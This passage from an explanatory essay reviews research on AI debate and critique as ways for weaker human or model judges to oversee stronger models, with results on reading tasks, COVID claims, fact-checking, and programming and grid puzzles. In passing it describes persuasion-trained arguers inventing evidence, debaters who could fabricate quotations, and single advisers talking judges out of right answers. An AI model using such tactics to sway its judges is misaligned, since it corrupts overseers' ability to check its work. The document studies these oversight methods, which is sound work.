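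In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models and used a program to mark which quotations really appeared in the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The accuracy of weaker models acting as judges rose from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas in the Old Bailey experiment, training prosecutors to persuade with no opponent had led them to invent evidence.

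Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the test in 2024 to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate still beat consultancy, but compared with letting the judge answer alone, it clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Debate's advantage also shrinks in the reading experiments when the judge can see the passage. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), this suggests that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence for judges rather than from helping them check it.

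Consultancy is also easy to beat, because the adviser must defend a wrong answer half the time. Most advisers people consult are more useful than that, so a debate can be better than consultancy and still be worse than an ordinary expert.

### Debates about claims people already have opinions on

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had views about COVID-19, 34 of them mainstream and 34 sceptical. Participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In each session, a participant judged a claim and then heard either two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides or a single copy that was right half the time. Each session had three rounds, and participants could ask questions.

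Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser barely changed it (61% before and 60% after). Mainstream participants gained most from hearing an opponent, finishing at 71% after debates and 56% after hearing one adviser. Sceptics finished at 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The single adviser did harm mainly by talking people out of right answers. When the adviser argued against a participant's first answer, the participant changed it 75% of the time if the adviser was right and 51% of the time if the adviser was wrong. The table shows how often participants gave up right and wrong answers under each arrangement.

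| Confidence in first answer | Wrong answers corrected after debate | Right answers abandoned after debate | Wrong answers corrected after one adviser | Right answers abandoned after one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 62% | 12% | 54% | 41% |
| 40% to 70% | 50% | 20% | 47% | 36% |
| Above 70% | 33% | 13% | 42% | 27% |

People kept far more of their right answers after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, but debate did not correct significantly more wrong answers at any level of confidence. A single convincing argument is least useful to the least confident people. In that group, a wrong answer was about five times as likely as a right one to change after a debate, but only 1.3 times as likely after hearing one adviser.

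Participants remained overconfident even after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident people are and whether they turn out to be right, so lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Participants scored slightly better than that after debates (0.231) and much worse after the single adviser (0.335). The experiment didn't test whether people would have done as well by reading the scientific papers the models cited.

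*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated fact-checker that uses the same arrangement. Two models argue from the same evidence about whether a claim is true, and a third decides. The researchers report that the system was 3.0% more accurate than earlier methods when it had the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, and 1.8% more accurate when a program had gathered the evidence. But they first had to train the deciding model on debates with known answers, because without training it judged complex claims poorly and sometimes just conformed.

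### What weak judges do with a critic

Elasky and colleagues studied judges who had all the information they needed but might lack the skill to use it. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. No model had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong, which made the comparison with a single adviser fairer. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples of coloured grids.

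One programming problem asked for a family tree with a given number of people and a given total. Each person's count is the number of their descendants plus one for themselves, and the total is the sum of these counts. For three people, the smallest possible total is 5, from a parent with a count of 3 and two children with a count of 1 each. A correct program must therefore reject totals of 3 and 4 for three people, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below 3.

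Without a critic, the judge tried the examples that came with the problem, found that they worked, and approved the program. When a critic pointed out that the smallest possible total was larger than the program assumed, the judge worked out the minimum itself and made up an impossible request for three people. The program still returned a tree, with a total of 5, so the judge rejected it. All three premises of the hope held here, since the critic found the error, could state it in a sentence, and gave the judge something to test.

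Across all the problems, this happened with some pairs of models and not with others. The table shows how often each judge was wrong.

| Proposer and critic, then judge | Judge sees only the solution | Solution and its defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 24% | 19% | 9% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 37% | 30% | 20% | 19% |
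| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 22% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B (programs) | 17% | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B (programs) | 25% | 24% | 23% | 22% |

In the first three rows, the judge made roughly a third to a half fewer errors after hearing a critic as well as the defence than after hearing the defence alone. Nearly all of that improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the last two rows, the critic hardly helped.

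The gain came mostly from the judge rejecting more wrong programs. Based on the figures for the larger Qwen pair, the judge approved about 95% of correct programs with or without a critic. It approved about 61% of wrong programs after hearing only the defence and 33% after a debate. Its approval therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 without a critic and 2.9 with one.

Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was present. The smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Because there were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, the experiment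 can't show which condition matters more.

In one of those failures, the critic correctly said that a program would go wrong if the input was zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge claimed that the program contained a special instruction for zero, which it did not, and said it was 99% sure the critic was wrong. The critic had pointed to the exact step, but the judge didn't examine it properly.

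Judges of the visual puzzles made a different mistake, accepting the proposer's account of the rule and checking only whether the solution followed it. This mistake accounted for between 89% and 100% of their wrong approvals. In one case, the proposer said the answer repeated the original grid in two quarters and flipped it in the other two. The judge confirmed some rows that the proposer had already shown it, but never tried the rule on the third worked example, where it fails. When a critic was present, the judge went back to the examples and rejected the solution.

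Another model, Claude Opus, classified these mistakes, and nobody has yet checked its classifications against a person's. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the error rates, which are based on known answers.

Critics make mistakes too. In the programming problems, 3% to 11% of their verdicts were objections to correct programs. One critic skipped a line while working through a program, concluded that the program gave the wrong answer, and repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed out the missing line. More often, critics in both kinds of problem missed real errors, approving a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of cases.

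### Why the results differ

Debate helps most when the judge lacks information that the debaters can show her. The readers in the hidden-story experiments could understand the sentences they were shown, so a relevant one could settle the matter. A judge who lacks the skill to interpret the evidence has a harder task. If two economists show her the same table of figures and disagree about what it means, she may be unable to use either explanation.

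Quotations help only if the judge can trust them. Khan and colleagues used a program to mark genuine ones, which served the same purpose as the unforgeable certificates in Milgrom and Roberts's model. Without it, a debater could have invented a quotation from the story, and if his opponent called it fake, the judge would have had to decide which of them sounded more honest. A genuine quotation can still mislead if it leaves out the next sentence, but then the opponent can quote that sentence.

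The arguers also need to be well matched. For the earlier listener, arguments score 1 on average for true claims and 0 for false ones, so she finds the true side more convincing 76% of the time when she hears both. If both arguers improve enough to raise every score by one point, that figure doesn't change. But if she hears only one arguer and counts any score above 1 as convincing, the same improvement lowers her likelihood ratio from 3.2 to 1.7. Hearing an opponent therefore protects her against a general rise in persuasive skill, which may be why more persuasive debaters did no harm in Khan's experiment.

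Hearing an opponent doesn't protect a listener if only one side's arguments improve. If arguments for the false claim score two points higher and arguments for the true claim stay the same, she will side with the truth 24% of the time. An overworked defense lawyer formally answers the prosecution's case, but the jury may end up worse informed than if it had heard neither side.

Debaters may also argue better for what they believe, as the human advisors in Jones and colleagues' experiments seemed to. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, and recorded which side each model took. The models then debated each other in front of a weaker model. All four were more persuasive when they defended the side they had originally taken.

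But the effect may not come from better arguing. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time whichever models were debating, so its own leaning probably mattered a lot. If the debaters tended to share that leaning, they would have won more often on their own side however well they argued. When another model compared individual arguments without being told the debaters' views, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

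When Carro and colleagues had models debate in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one pairing. The second speaker could answer what the first had just said, and nobody could answer the second speaker's last speech. They also ran debates in which both sides wrote each round before seeing the other's text. A listener can likewise ask for both cases in writing before either side reads the other's.
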